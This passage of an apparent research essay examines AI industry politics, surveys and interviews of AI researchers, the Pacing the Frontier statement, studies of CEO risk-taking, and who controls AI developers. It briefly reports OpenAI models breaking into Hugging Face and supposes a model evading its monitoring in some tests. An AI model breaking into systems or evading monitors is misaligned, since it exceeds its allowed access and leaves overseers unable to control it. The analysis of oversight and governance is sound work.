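Anthropic is the best-known donor on the other side. In February 2026, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit connected with the Public First super PACs. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and that opponents of regulation had already received vast resources. Dario Amodei gave another $1 million to a Public First super PAC. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the same super PAC more than $2 million.

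Some individual investors also supported regulation. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funded a super PAC that spent $977,000 to help Manny Rutinel win a Democratic primary in Colorado. Rutinel then unseated a Republican congressman whom Public First had spent $600,000 to defeat. According to Citation Needed, a different super PAC with Silicon Valley backing received $4 million to support Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. The donations show that Wiener still had some support in the industry after writing the bill, though the donors may have backed him for his position on housing or another issue rather than on AI regulation.

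Public First's candidates did not do much better than its rival's. Besides backing Bores, it spent $857,000 on the Republican who lost to Moskowitz in Florida. Its more successful picks included Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator who kept his seat in Nebraska.

Donors who favor caution can have financial motives too. Strict rules may cost Anthropic less than they cost its competitors if it already follows similar ones, and may help it attract customers who want a careful supplier. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats both camps as part of the same problem. The Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, calculates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the election. It argues that all these donors have a clear interest in how the government regulates AI.

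People at the same company can also disagree about regulation. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI employees said they would contribute more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stronger AI rules and opposes Leading the Future. That was less than 1% of what OpenAI's president and his wife had given to Leading the Future, so campaign donations are a poor guide to what most people at an AI company want.

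## What AI researchers and company staff say they want

Few people at any AI company make large political donations, but thousands of people who work on AI have answered surveys about it, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public statement in July 2026. The survey answers are good evidence of how fast respondents want AI to advance and what they fear from it, but weaker evidence of whether they want upheaval, because the questions were not designed to measure that.

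### The pace researchers preferred in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They asked what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

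| Preferred pace | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Among researchers, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster progress. Few wanted a large change, and 80% chose either the current speed or the option just above or below it.

These answers are more useful because respondents were told to assume that all projects change speed together. A researcher who wants to hurry only because rivals are hurrying should choose slower progress here, since the rivals would slow down too. The 39% who wanted faster progress must have had another reason, most likely hope of benefits, because respondents were judging what would be best for humanity. That question also means that the 16% who chose "much faster" are not an estimate of how many researchers want upheaval. Someone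 who would enjoy the collapse of old institutions, but expected people to suffer from it, could honestly choose "much slower".

Many respondents did not want AI to slow down even though they thought it might be disastrous. Grace and colleagues also asked about the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. Only 35% wanted slower progress, so at least roughly 23% must have seen that much danger but not wanted a slowdown.

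Rivalry cannot explain that. It looks like a high tolerance for risk, but some researchers may have thought a slower pace would not make AI any safer, and so had no reason to want one, however great the danger. Others may have expected gains large enough to justify the risk. In the same survey, 70% said society should give AI safety research a higher priority, a majority so large that it must include some of those who wanted faster progress.

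Comparing researchers in companies and universities could show whether AI companies attract people who want a faster pace. Grace and colleagues do not report the answers on pace separately for the two groups, but their comparison of expected outcomes shows little difference. The median researcher in each group gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. For an extremely good outcome, the median was 12.75% in industry and 10% in universities.

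Grace and colleagues paid $50 for a survey of about 16 minutes, but only 15% of the people who received the invitation took part. Researchers in industry were less likely to respond than academics. But only about 10% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a cause to promote probably did not dominate the results.

The answers are also three years old. Respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. By July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. A researcher who was content with the speed of AI progress in 2023 may well think it too fast in 2026.

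### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London, gives a calmer impression. The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analyzed responses from 4,260 of them, or 4.3%. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which appears to count everyone who started the survey. Of the respondents they analyzed, 77% worked at universities or research organizations.

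O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named the problem of keeping AI under human control.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. They criticize the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues for treating AI scientists as experts who can predict the chance of extinction. The criticism has some merit, because respondents' forecasts differed greatly depending on how the question was worded. Those asked how many years AI would take to surpass people at every task gave it a 50% chance within 17 years, while those asked how likely this was by particular dates gave it a 50% chance within 34 years.

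Still, the two surveys are compatible. A researcher might put the long-run chance of extinction at 5%, think a flood of fake videos is almost certain within a year, and name misinformation as the main worry. The 3% includes only people whose main worry is extinction, and many others may also take it seriously.

The answers about society are more relevant to the accusation against AI developers. O'Donovan and colleagues classed 5.2% of answers as worries about general effects on society, such as changes to relationships and social norms. If answers about lost jobs are included, up to 12% of respondents were most worried about the kind of upheaval that a disruption-seeker would welcome.

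Even so, about 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a British government survey, the figures for the public were 57% and 28%. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% expected both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Scientists who expect both and continue their work are accepting high risks, but the expected benefits give them a reason to do so.

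In another survey, 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, chose between two priorities. About 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The other 23% put general intelligence first. Frontier developers are trying to build general intelligence, so their staff may come disproportionately from that minority.

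### What experts and the public think AI companies may do

A 2025 Pew Research Center report compared the views of 1,013 American AI experts with those of more than 5,000 other adults. The experts were more optimistic, particularly about medicine, education and the economy, but according to O'Donovan and colleagues both groups wanted more regulation. Broockman and colleagues surveyed technology entrepreneurs and found them generally conservative about regulation. The two surveys took place years apart and asked different questions, but they suggest that researchers' opinions are a poor guide to those of founders.

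People who build AI have more to gain than the public does from training it on copyrighted work. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared the views of 76 practitioners from academia and industry with those of 212 members of the public, after removing unsuitable responses. They recruited participants in 2025 through mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, so the response rate can't be calculated. About 31% of the practitioners thought companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted work without the owners' consent, compared with 4% of the public.

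This is a mild case of imposing risks on people who never agreed to them. Companies and their staff gain from free training data, while writers and artists bear the cost. But the 31% is about 24 people, and 64% of the practitioners opposed the practice. Those who supported it could also have answered out of self-interest, without any liking for disruption.

Loakman and Lin also found that 55% of practitioners who used AI at work did so without their employer's endorsement, compared with 43% of the public. This is weak evidence of a relaxed attitude to rules, because some employers may have had no policy on AI, and using a chatbot without approval is far less serious than releasing a dangerous system.

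### Interviews on automating AI research

Most people in these surveys work outside frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, of whom seven worked at frontier developers and four had done so before. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and about 14% of the 182 people invited took part.

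The interviews were about AI systems that take over the work of designing better AI. Twenty of the 25 participants called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Almost all participants favored making companies disclose more about their work. They disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a system crossed them.

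Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems that could speed up AI research for their own use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that a company would want to preserve its advantage over competitors. In 10 interviews, participants gave financial pressure as a reason to release such systems instead. A startup founder said that "Holding a model back is expensive", because AI companies have to raise billions of dollars and show investors that revenue is growing.

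Participants explained release decisions mainly by money and competition. They also described a culture of boasting about new capabilities, which some expected to make those capabilities public. This was the closest they came to describing a desire for disruption, but people boast to gain status, and they can do that without a disruptive system.

The participants were not typical AI researchers. Field and colleagues recruited seven of them through papers on subjects such as AI self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through referrals and professional contacts. People who already study automated AI research are more likely than their colleagues to rank it among the most serious dangers.

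### Jasmine Sun's conversations

Jasmine Sun's interviews were less structured and more personal. She told Qureshi that she spends an hour with each researcher from a frontier developer, whether a friend or a stranger, and asks for their broad views on AI. Among other things, she asks what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. They expected few jobs to remain for such a person and called it a scary time.

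These researchers expected an upheaval and were helping to cause it, but they spoke of it with dread. People who wanted disruption would presumably have sounded happier about it. The researchers' mix of optimism, fatalism and fear of being left behind suggests that they accept upheaval without wanting it. However, they may have sounded more sympathetic because they were asked about a teenager, and someone who relished upheaval might hide it from a journalist, even off the record.

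Sun met a smaller group who did not mind if humans lost control. One man, whom she called very influential, imagined people happy but powerless, watching AI-tailored entertainment in virtual-reality headsets. He told her he was far more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

He was indifferent to human control, but he did not express a wish to see institutions fall, and he imagined people living comfortably. Sun worries about such views because it is hard to make progress on safety policy with people who do not agree that humans should stay in charge.

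Sun says the "doomer" label discourages young people from careful work by implying that cautious people would have opposed the Industrial Revolution. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so even a few people avoiding such work could matter a great deal.

In the 2023 survey, 39% of researchers wanted faster progress. If they were twice as likely as the other researchers to join a frontier developer, this kind of sorting would make them about 56% of its researchers, even if nobody changed their mind.

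Sun thinks public warnings from pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have helped protect technical safety research from this stigma. That research is much of the work she is concerned about, so the label may do more harm to proposals for regulation. She says it has been a very effective insult in Washington when regulation is discussed.

Nobody else can check Sun's off-the-record conversations, and she could interview only people willing to talk to her. Her account is good evidence that some influential people are indifferent to human control, but a few memorable conversations can make a rare opinion seem common.

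### The Pacing the Frontier statement

Less than two months after Sun's interview, hundreds of employees at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a request for ways to slow AI down. It appeared on July 28, 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized it, according to Notebookcheck.

The statement's signers say that AI could help create a much better future, but that this is not guaranteed. They see a "real risk" that automated research will speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may therefore need the option to slow AI development while it deals with new dangers, improves security and strengthens oversight. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow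 all the leading developers together. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those "technical and governance tools".

The AI staff who asked the US for a way to pace AI do not ask anyone to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They also don't propose what level of danger should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last or who should decide. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the request. The companies lost little by supporting a request with so few specifics.

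In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signers (867 named and 267 anonymous). The table's last column comes from a slightly later count by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask took the number of employees from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers on the first day | Approximate share of staff |
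|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated |
| Others | 18 | Not calculated |

The Google percentage is probably too high, because Trask seems to have compared signers from all of Google with the staff of Google DeepMind alone.

The signers included some of the most senior people in the industry:

- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann
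- OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen
- Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao
- Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan
- John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines

The list later grew to 1,324 names, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and by then included OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

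### What the signatures mean

On the first day, 70 signers added personal comments, which show how much they disagreed about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, people must coordinate to slow the race. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned attempt could do more harm than good.

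Luke Drago of Thinking Machines shared Guillaume Verdon's fear that slowing AI could concentrate power in a few hands. Unlike Verdon, he saw this as a reason to prepare, arguing that a mechanism invented during a crisis would probably be bad.

About a quarter of the comments mention competition or a race, and no commenter accuses a company's leaders of wanting upheaval. Most employees would hesitate to make that accusation publicly under their own names, but the five anonymous comments covered the same subjects as the rest, such as racing, cyberattacks and a society that is not ready.

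The signers chose to sign, so they are not a random sample of AI company staff. Anthropic supplied about half of the signatures in Trask's count but had only about a fifth of the staff at the three companies. According to thezvi, the organizers also seem to have focused on well-known people. Employees whose chief executive or chief scientist had signed could add their names with little risk, and some may have felt pressure to.

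Employees who did not sign the statement did not necessarily oppose it, since some may never have seen it and others may have thought it too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the text was "softpedaling" the danger. Going by the signatures, at least one in ten Anthropic employees wanted governments to be able to slow AI, and the true share could be far higher.

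Employees of xAI were conspicuously missing from the statement's signatories, as thezvi pointed out. They may have disagreed with the statement, feared their employer's reaction or never been invited to sign, so their absence alone is weak evidence of what they want.

The organizers chose wording that people could sign comfortably even if they wanted to avoid the "doomer" label. As thezvi observed, they wrote of "pacing" where earlier campaigners had called for a pause or a shutdown, and they did not spell out the threat of extinction. The large number of named signers therefore need not contradict Sun's claim that caution carries low status.

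One signer, Vie McCoy of OpenAI, addressed "my accelerationist followers". McCoy promised to fight any permanent pause and stood with them "on the side of eliminating death and disease", but thought cool heads should prevail for now. McCoy evidently wants rapid progress for its benefits and, as someone with that motive should, will accept some delay to secure them.

### Why staff opinions reveal little about release decisions

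Most of the people in these surveys and on this list do not decide when to release an AI system. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides, and the company has about 10,000 other employees. A survey of the whole company would give almost the same results whether or not the chief executive enjoyed upheaval.

Senior staff can advise, object or resign, so these numbers understate how much their opinions matter. But a company's leader may have different priorities. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Meta's chief AI scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and that on the day it appeared, Mark Zuckerberg argued for spreading "personal superintelligence" widely. He presented this as a way to prevent a few companies and governments from controlling AI. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the statement, but Amodei was the only chief executive among the first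 20 names listed.

These sources make it less plausible that a love of upheaval is widespread among AI researchers. Many researchers name lost jobs or social change as their greatest worry, 70% want more safety research, and Sun's interviewees dread what is coming. People can hide an unattractive motive, but it is unlikely that thousands did so in anonymous surveys about other subjects. This evidence cannot rule out a small group of disruption-seekers, or a single one in charge of a company.

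A better survey question would separate wanting upheaval from wanting its benefits. Researchers could ask AI developers to choose between two futures with the same cures, wealth and chance of disaster, one reached through gradual reform and the other through the collapse of existing institutions. Anyone who preferred the collapse would value upheaval for itself. Researchers could then measure how much by finding how much extra risk of disaster that person would accept before switching to gradual reform.

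## How a chief executive's appetite for risk affects product safety

Management researchers have spent four decades studying how much a leader's personality affects a company, mostly at firms that make products such as food, medicines and machinery. They have good evidence that it affects financial risk and weaker evidence that it affects product safety.

Much of this research starts from upper-echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed in 1984. They reasoned that senior managers receive far more information than they can absorb, so their values and experience influence what they look at, what they notice and how they interpret it. Two managers could therefore read the same report and make different choices, each believing the facts required theirs. Suppose an AI model evades its monitoring in 3 of 1,000 tests. A chief executive who used to design aircraft might see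 three failures that need explaining, while one who used to run a shopping website might see a 99.7% success rate.

If the theory is right, outsiders can partly predict a company's choices from its leaders' characteristics. Executives rarely take personality tests for researchers, so Hambrick and Mason suggested using visible facts such as age, education and career. Later researchers added hobbies, speeches and pay.

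### How a leader's taste reaches a decision

A chief executive's choice of advisers can influence a safety decision made months later. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, appoints the members and chair of the group that recommends whether to release a model. A chief executive who disliked delay could pick people who also disliked it, and would then seldom need to overrule them. Rewards can have a similar effect. If promotions go to engineers who launch products and not to those who find reasons to wait, ambitious staff will find fewer reasons to delay a launch.

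Deadlines shift the burden of proof to the people who want more time for testing. Suppose testers want six weeks, but the chief executive has already announced a launch in two. The testers must now justify every extra day, often before they have the results to do so. Without the announcement, the product team might have had to show that the system was ready.

Leaders also differ in which warnings they take seriously. In *See You in Court*, O'Reilly, Doerr and Chatman (2018) studied narcissistic chief executives, who feel superior and entitled, want power and admiration, and become hostile when challenged. Employees at 32 companies rated their chief executives. Companies with more narcissistic leaders were more likely to be involved in lawsuits, and their lawsuits lasted longer. In two follow-up experiments, narcissistic participants paid less attention to objective estimates of risk when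 deciding whether to settle a lawsuit, and were less willing to take expert advice.

The sample of companies is small, and a lawsuit doesn't prove that a product is unsafe. But the experiments suggest how a leader with no desire for disruption could still approve a dangerous release, by dismissing a new warning from safety staff and continuing to believe an older, lower estimate of the risk.

The record of a single decision can be misleading because a leader starts to influence the decision long before it is made. If every adviser recommended release, the system may have been safe, or the cautious advisers may have already left. To tell which, a researcher would need to know whom the leader had hired and promoted, and what had happened to people who objected in the past.

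### Chief executives who fly

*CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies* (Cain and McKeon, 2016) uses a pilot's license as a sign of sensation seeking in chief executives. Earlier research found that wanting to fly a plane is one of the best predictors of the thrill-seeking part of the trait. Flying small aircraft is also dangerous, with 21.5 deaths per million hours, more than 30 times the rate for driving.

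Cain and McKeon searched American aviation records for the chief executives of large listed companies, and checked the matches against birth dates, home addresses and other personal details. Their sample had 179 pilots and 2,931 chief executives who were not pilots, whose companies they followed between 1992 and 2009. The pilots seem to have flown mainly for pleasure, since about half lacked the qualification needed to fly in poor visibility, which would have made regular business travel impractical.

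Share prices were more volatile at companies run by pilots. Average volatility in the sample was about 39% a year, and having a pilot in charge added about 3 percentage points after Cain and McKeon accounted for industry, company size, debt, pay and the chief executive's age. This was more than twice the effect of a typical difference in debt between companies.

The pilots' companies also borrowed more. Debt was 22% of assets at the median company, and having a pilot as chief executive added 2.5 percentage points. The odds that a pilot's company would complete an acquisition in a given year were about a third higher. Acquisitions generally made companies in the sample less volatile, but acquisitions by pilots tended to make them more volatile.

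Cain and McKeon found no sign that acquisitions by chief executives who were pilots destroyed shareholder value overall. Among companies with few growth opportunities of their own, investors reacted better to the pilots' deals than to those of other chief executives. Sunder, Sunder and Zhang (2017), in *Pilot CEOs and corporate innovation*, found that companies run by pilots also had more success with patents, which were cited more often and were more varied and original. A board that refused to hire sensation seekers might therefore get a steadier company with fewer new ideas.

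These results measure financial risk, not danger to the public. Volatility includes rises in the share price as well as falls, and when a company borrows too much, the people who lose money are mostly investors who chose to take part. A company can also borrow heavily and still test its products thoroughly. In *Flying CEOs* (Chapla, 2012), Matthew Cain said that private pilots tend to take risks in "a calculated and methodical manner". Pilots work through a checklist before takeoff and learn to cancel a flight in bad weather. An executive with those habits might be more patient with safety testing than one who has never flown.

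### Narcissism, stock options and recalls

Studies of product recalls are more directly relevant to safety. In *Me, myself, and I* (2017), the marketing researcher Saim Kashmiri and colleagues argue that companies with narcissistic chief executives introduce more new products, and more radical ones, but are also more likely to have product-harm crises. As with the pilots, the same trait may make a company both more inventive and riskier, but here customers bear some of the risk.

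A chief executive's power and age also seem to matter. Byun and Al-Shammari (2021), in *When narcissistic CEOs meet power*, examined recalls of packaged consumer goods from 2006 to 2013. Structural power, which comes from a leader's position, and ownership power, which comes from holding shares, changed the relationship between narcissism and recalls in different ways. Young narcissistic chief executives were more likely to have recalls than older ones.

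Pay can encourage carelessness in leaders of any personality. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so the executive gains if the price rises and can leave the option unused if it falls. Suppose the fixed price and the current share price are both $100, and a risky product is equally likely to send the shares to $150 or $50. On average, shareholders gain nothing, but the executive gains $25 per option. A venture fund has a similar incentive.

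Adam Wowak and colleagues looked for this effect among 386 executives of companies that made food, personal-care or health products between 2004 and 2011. Inverse's *Executives With Huge Pay Packages Preside Over More Product Recalls* describes a strong correlation between large stock option grants and serious recalls but gives no figure. Wowak suggested that options could make chief executives ignore what might go wrong. Companies led by their founders or by longer-serving chief executives had fewer recalls.

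*The Politics of Product Safety* (2025) examines political ideology in top management teams alongside serious recalls of medical products. Ideology is closer than narcissism to the creeds that some AI leaders endorse, but it is hard to measure, so researchers often infer it from campaign donations. These can mislead, as Greg Brockman's donation to Leading the Future showed.

These studies are relevant to AI developers only by analogy, because none of them measured whether executives wanted upheaval. A narcissistic executive who wants admiration, or one with stock options who wants the share price to rise, might rush a product to market and still be dismayed if it harmed anyone.

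### What a recall count measures

Kevin Mayo, George Ball and Alex Mills studied 125 listed consumer-product companies, which appointed 307 new chief executives and announced 584 voluntary recalls between 1992 and 2016. According to Carrier Management, a trade publication for insurers, recalls were 77% higher in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later on. A high number of recalls may be a sign of carelessness or of unusual honesty about mistakes.

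Mayo, Ball and Mills think that new chief executives announce more recalls because they can blame their predecessors. Products are unlikely to have become more dangerous whenever a new leader arrived and safer after three years. The pattern was stronger when the previous leader had left in bad circumstances and was easier to blame. Longer-serving chief executives are more likely to be blamed themselves, and may leave some defects unannounced. The researchers had no data on whether leaders do this consciously.

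Recall counts can rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose a company sells 20 defective products a year and recalls half of them. A new chief executive cuts the number of defective products to 15 and recalls 80% of them. Recalls rise from 10 to 12 a year, which looks 20% worse, but the number of defective products left on sale falls from 10 to 3.

Founders have fewer recalls, but that may not mean their products are safer. Founders may care more about a product that bears their name, or have more to lose because they own so many shares. A founder who has always run the company also has no predecessor to blame for a defect, and so may be more tempted to conceal it. Either care or concealment would lower the number of recalls, but concealment would leave customers with hazardous products. Mayo gave the example of Peloton, which hesitated to recall its hazardous treadmills while its co-founder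 John Foley was chief executive. Mayo thought Foley knew he would take the blame, though that is an outsider's guess about his motive.

Better data would include the date a company discovered each defect. The US Food and Drug Administration requires this date when companies announce a recall. Among makers of medical products, the average delay between discovery and recall is about 90 days. The regulator of ordinary consumer goods did not collect this date, which made delays there easier to hide.

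Counts of AI accidents depend on what developers find and disclose. OpenAI disclosed that its model had broken into Hugging Face, but a company that never looked for such behavior would have had nothing to disclose. A fair comparison between developers would need to include how hard each one searched, when it found the problem and how quickly it told others.

### Bold leaders or bold companies

A company that takes risks under a bold chief executive may have planned to take them before hiring that person. Chapla points out that a board can learn about a candidate's sensation seeking in advance, by checking their driving record if they don't fly planes. A board that wants to borrow money and buy competitors may choose a pilot because they seem suited to that plan. The chief executive then acts on the board's appetite for risk as well as their own.

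Cain and McKeon partly addressed this problem by comparing the same company under different leaders. In that comparison, having a pilot as chief executive had a slightly larger effect on volatility, at 3.5 percentage points, so the effect can't simply be due to pilots working at companies that are always volatile. But a board might change its strategy and its chief executive at the same time. Pilots' pay also rewarded volatility more, which could mean that boards wanted them to be bold.

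Boards may mistake narcissism for a strength. O'Reilly and colleagues cite research in which narcissists made better first impressions and were more likely to emerge as leaders, but their coworkers did not later rate them as better leaders.

Founders are harder to study, because no board hired them and there is often no earlier leader to compare them with. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has led Meta since it was founded. If a founder and the company have both been bold from the start, a researcher can't separate the founder's influence from that of the investors and staff who joined because they liked the founder's approach.

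The measures of personality are often indirect as well. One common index of narcissism includes the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report. Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘My way’?* (2022) describes a study in which Christian Resick and colleagues assessed 106 chief executives from speeches, interviews and letters to shareholders, using about 7,000 words on each person. Several raters scored each leader on 11 adjectives, such as "persistent" and "self-pitying". Chief executives often have help with their speeches and letters, so the scores may reflect the work of their communications staff.

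Resick's team also found that confident leaders are not always reckless. Those with a high but realistic opinion of themselves departed from their rivals' strategies mainly in fast-changing industries rather than stable ones. AI is changing fast, so a founder who ignores conventional wisdom might be responding sensibly. Resick suggested that starting to disregard feedback is a better sign of overconfidence. At an AI developer, the leader's response to a bad test result would be the most revealing example.

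Later research has also contradicted some findings. O'Reilly and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which companies with narcissistic leaders suffered more during the 2007 financial crisis but recovered better. A 2017 study found that such companies took more risk before the crisis and did worse after it.

Even the more reliable effects are modest. The extra volatility associated with a chief executive who is a pilot, 3 percentage points, is about 8% of the average. If sensation seeking raised a leader's risk tolerance by the same proportion, the highest risk they would accept would rise from 1% to 1.08%. This would support only the weak form of the accusation against AI developers.

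But the 8% is an average for large listed companies, where boards, lenders and shareholders can restrain most chief executives. An unusual leader with fewer restraints could have a much larger effect.

### Managerial discretion

Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein introduced the idea of managerial discretion in 1987 to explain why leaders matter greatly in some companies and hardly at all in others. They argued that a leader's discretion depends on the industry, the company and the leader. A leader has few choices at an electricity supplier with regulated prices and old power stations, but many at a young software company, especially if the board is weak and the leader is good at seeing options that others miss.

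Chief executives of frontier AI developers tend to have a lot of discretion. Their companies' products are new, the law leaves many decisions about testing and release to the companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not set numerical limits on acceptable risk. Skilled staff can restrain a chief executive by threatening to leave, and governments can intervene, but both are harder to do if staff or governments learn about a decision only after the release.

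A simple formula shows how discretion changes the effect of personality. Let x be the highest risk the leader would accept, y the highest risk everyone else with influence would accept, and d the leader's share of the influence, from 0 to 1. The company's limit is then

d × x + (1 − d) × y

Suppose everyone else would accept 1%. The table shows the company's limit under three leaders.

| Leader's own limit | Company's limit with little discretion (d = 0.25) | Company's limit with great discretion (d = 0.9) |
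|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 2% | 4.6% |

Replacing the most cautious chief executive with the boldest raises the company's limit by a factor of about 16 when the chief executive has great discretion, and by a factor of 2.5 when the chief executive has little. Greater discretion therefore makes a careful leader's company safer and a reckless leader's company more dangerous.

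Real decisions don't vary smoothly with a chief executive's appetite for risk, because a board with a veto can block a release completely. Financial commitments also limit a chief executive's discretion. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual payments due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A chief executive who wanted to stop selling new models for a year would still have to make those payments.

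### Who can overrule the chief executive

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose who controls the votes. The table compares who could dismiss the chief executive at five AI developers.

| Company | Chief executive | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Only Musk, through his own votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace |
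| Alphabet, which owns Google | Sundar Pichai | The board, whose members Larry Page and Sergey Brin can together replace |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board, most of whose members a trust elects |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board, whose members a nonprofit appoints |

Musk has by far the most protection. SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class B shares that carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Musk controls most of these shares and held 85.1% of all votes before the sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

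Only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), investors pointed out that he would therefore have to vote against himself to lose his job. This is unusual even among companies with powerful founders. In most of them, the board keeps at least the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, as the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* explains. SpaceX is also a "controlled company", so the stock exchange does not require it to have a majority of independent directors.

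Zuckerberg has almost as much power. He is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive (Meta, 2026), and he controls more than 61% of the votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. His board could dismiss him, but he could vote the directors out at the next board election.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control about 53% of the votes but do not run the company. Both sit on the board with Pichai, and John Hennessy chairs it, according to Alphabet (2026). The successionist views that Page once defended against Musk could therefore matter even though Page is not the chief executive. But Page would need support from Brin or other shareholders to win a vote, and being able to replace a chief executive is different from directing what the company releases.

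Anthropic divides power among more people. When it went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders kept a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. That vote elects three of the seven directors, Zinner reports, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. No co-founder controls the share alone. If most of them can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The co-founders lose control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

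Anthropic's trust is a stronger check on one founder than on all of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees could overrule it by acting together. He also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees are the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be well qualified to notice that a chief executive has become reckless, but they would need others to tell them whether a model is safe.

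OpenAI's arrangements are less transparent. In June 2026, it filed confidentially for a possible share sale (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it said that its nonprofit foundation would appoint the directors of the business and could remove them. Altman therefore has less formal protection than Musk or Zuckerberg, although his return to the company days after the board dismissed him in 2023 shows that his power does not depend only on formal authority.

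Dismissing a chief executive is a slow way to stop a dangerous release. A chief executive can approve a model's release in an afternoon, while shareholders usually vote once a year and directors may not learn of a dispute until it is over. A rule that requires approval before a release, like the one that applies to some of Anthropic's releases, restrains a chief executive more directly than the threat of dismissal.

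### Why founder control makes personality matter more

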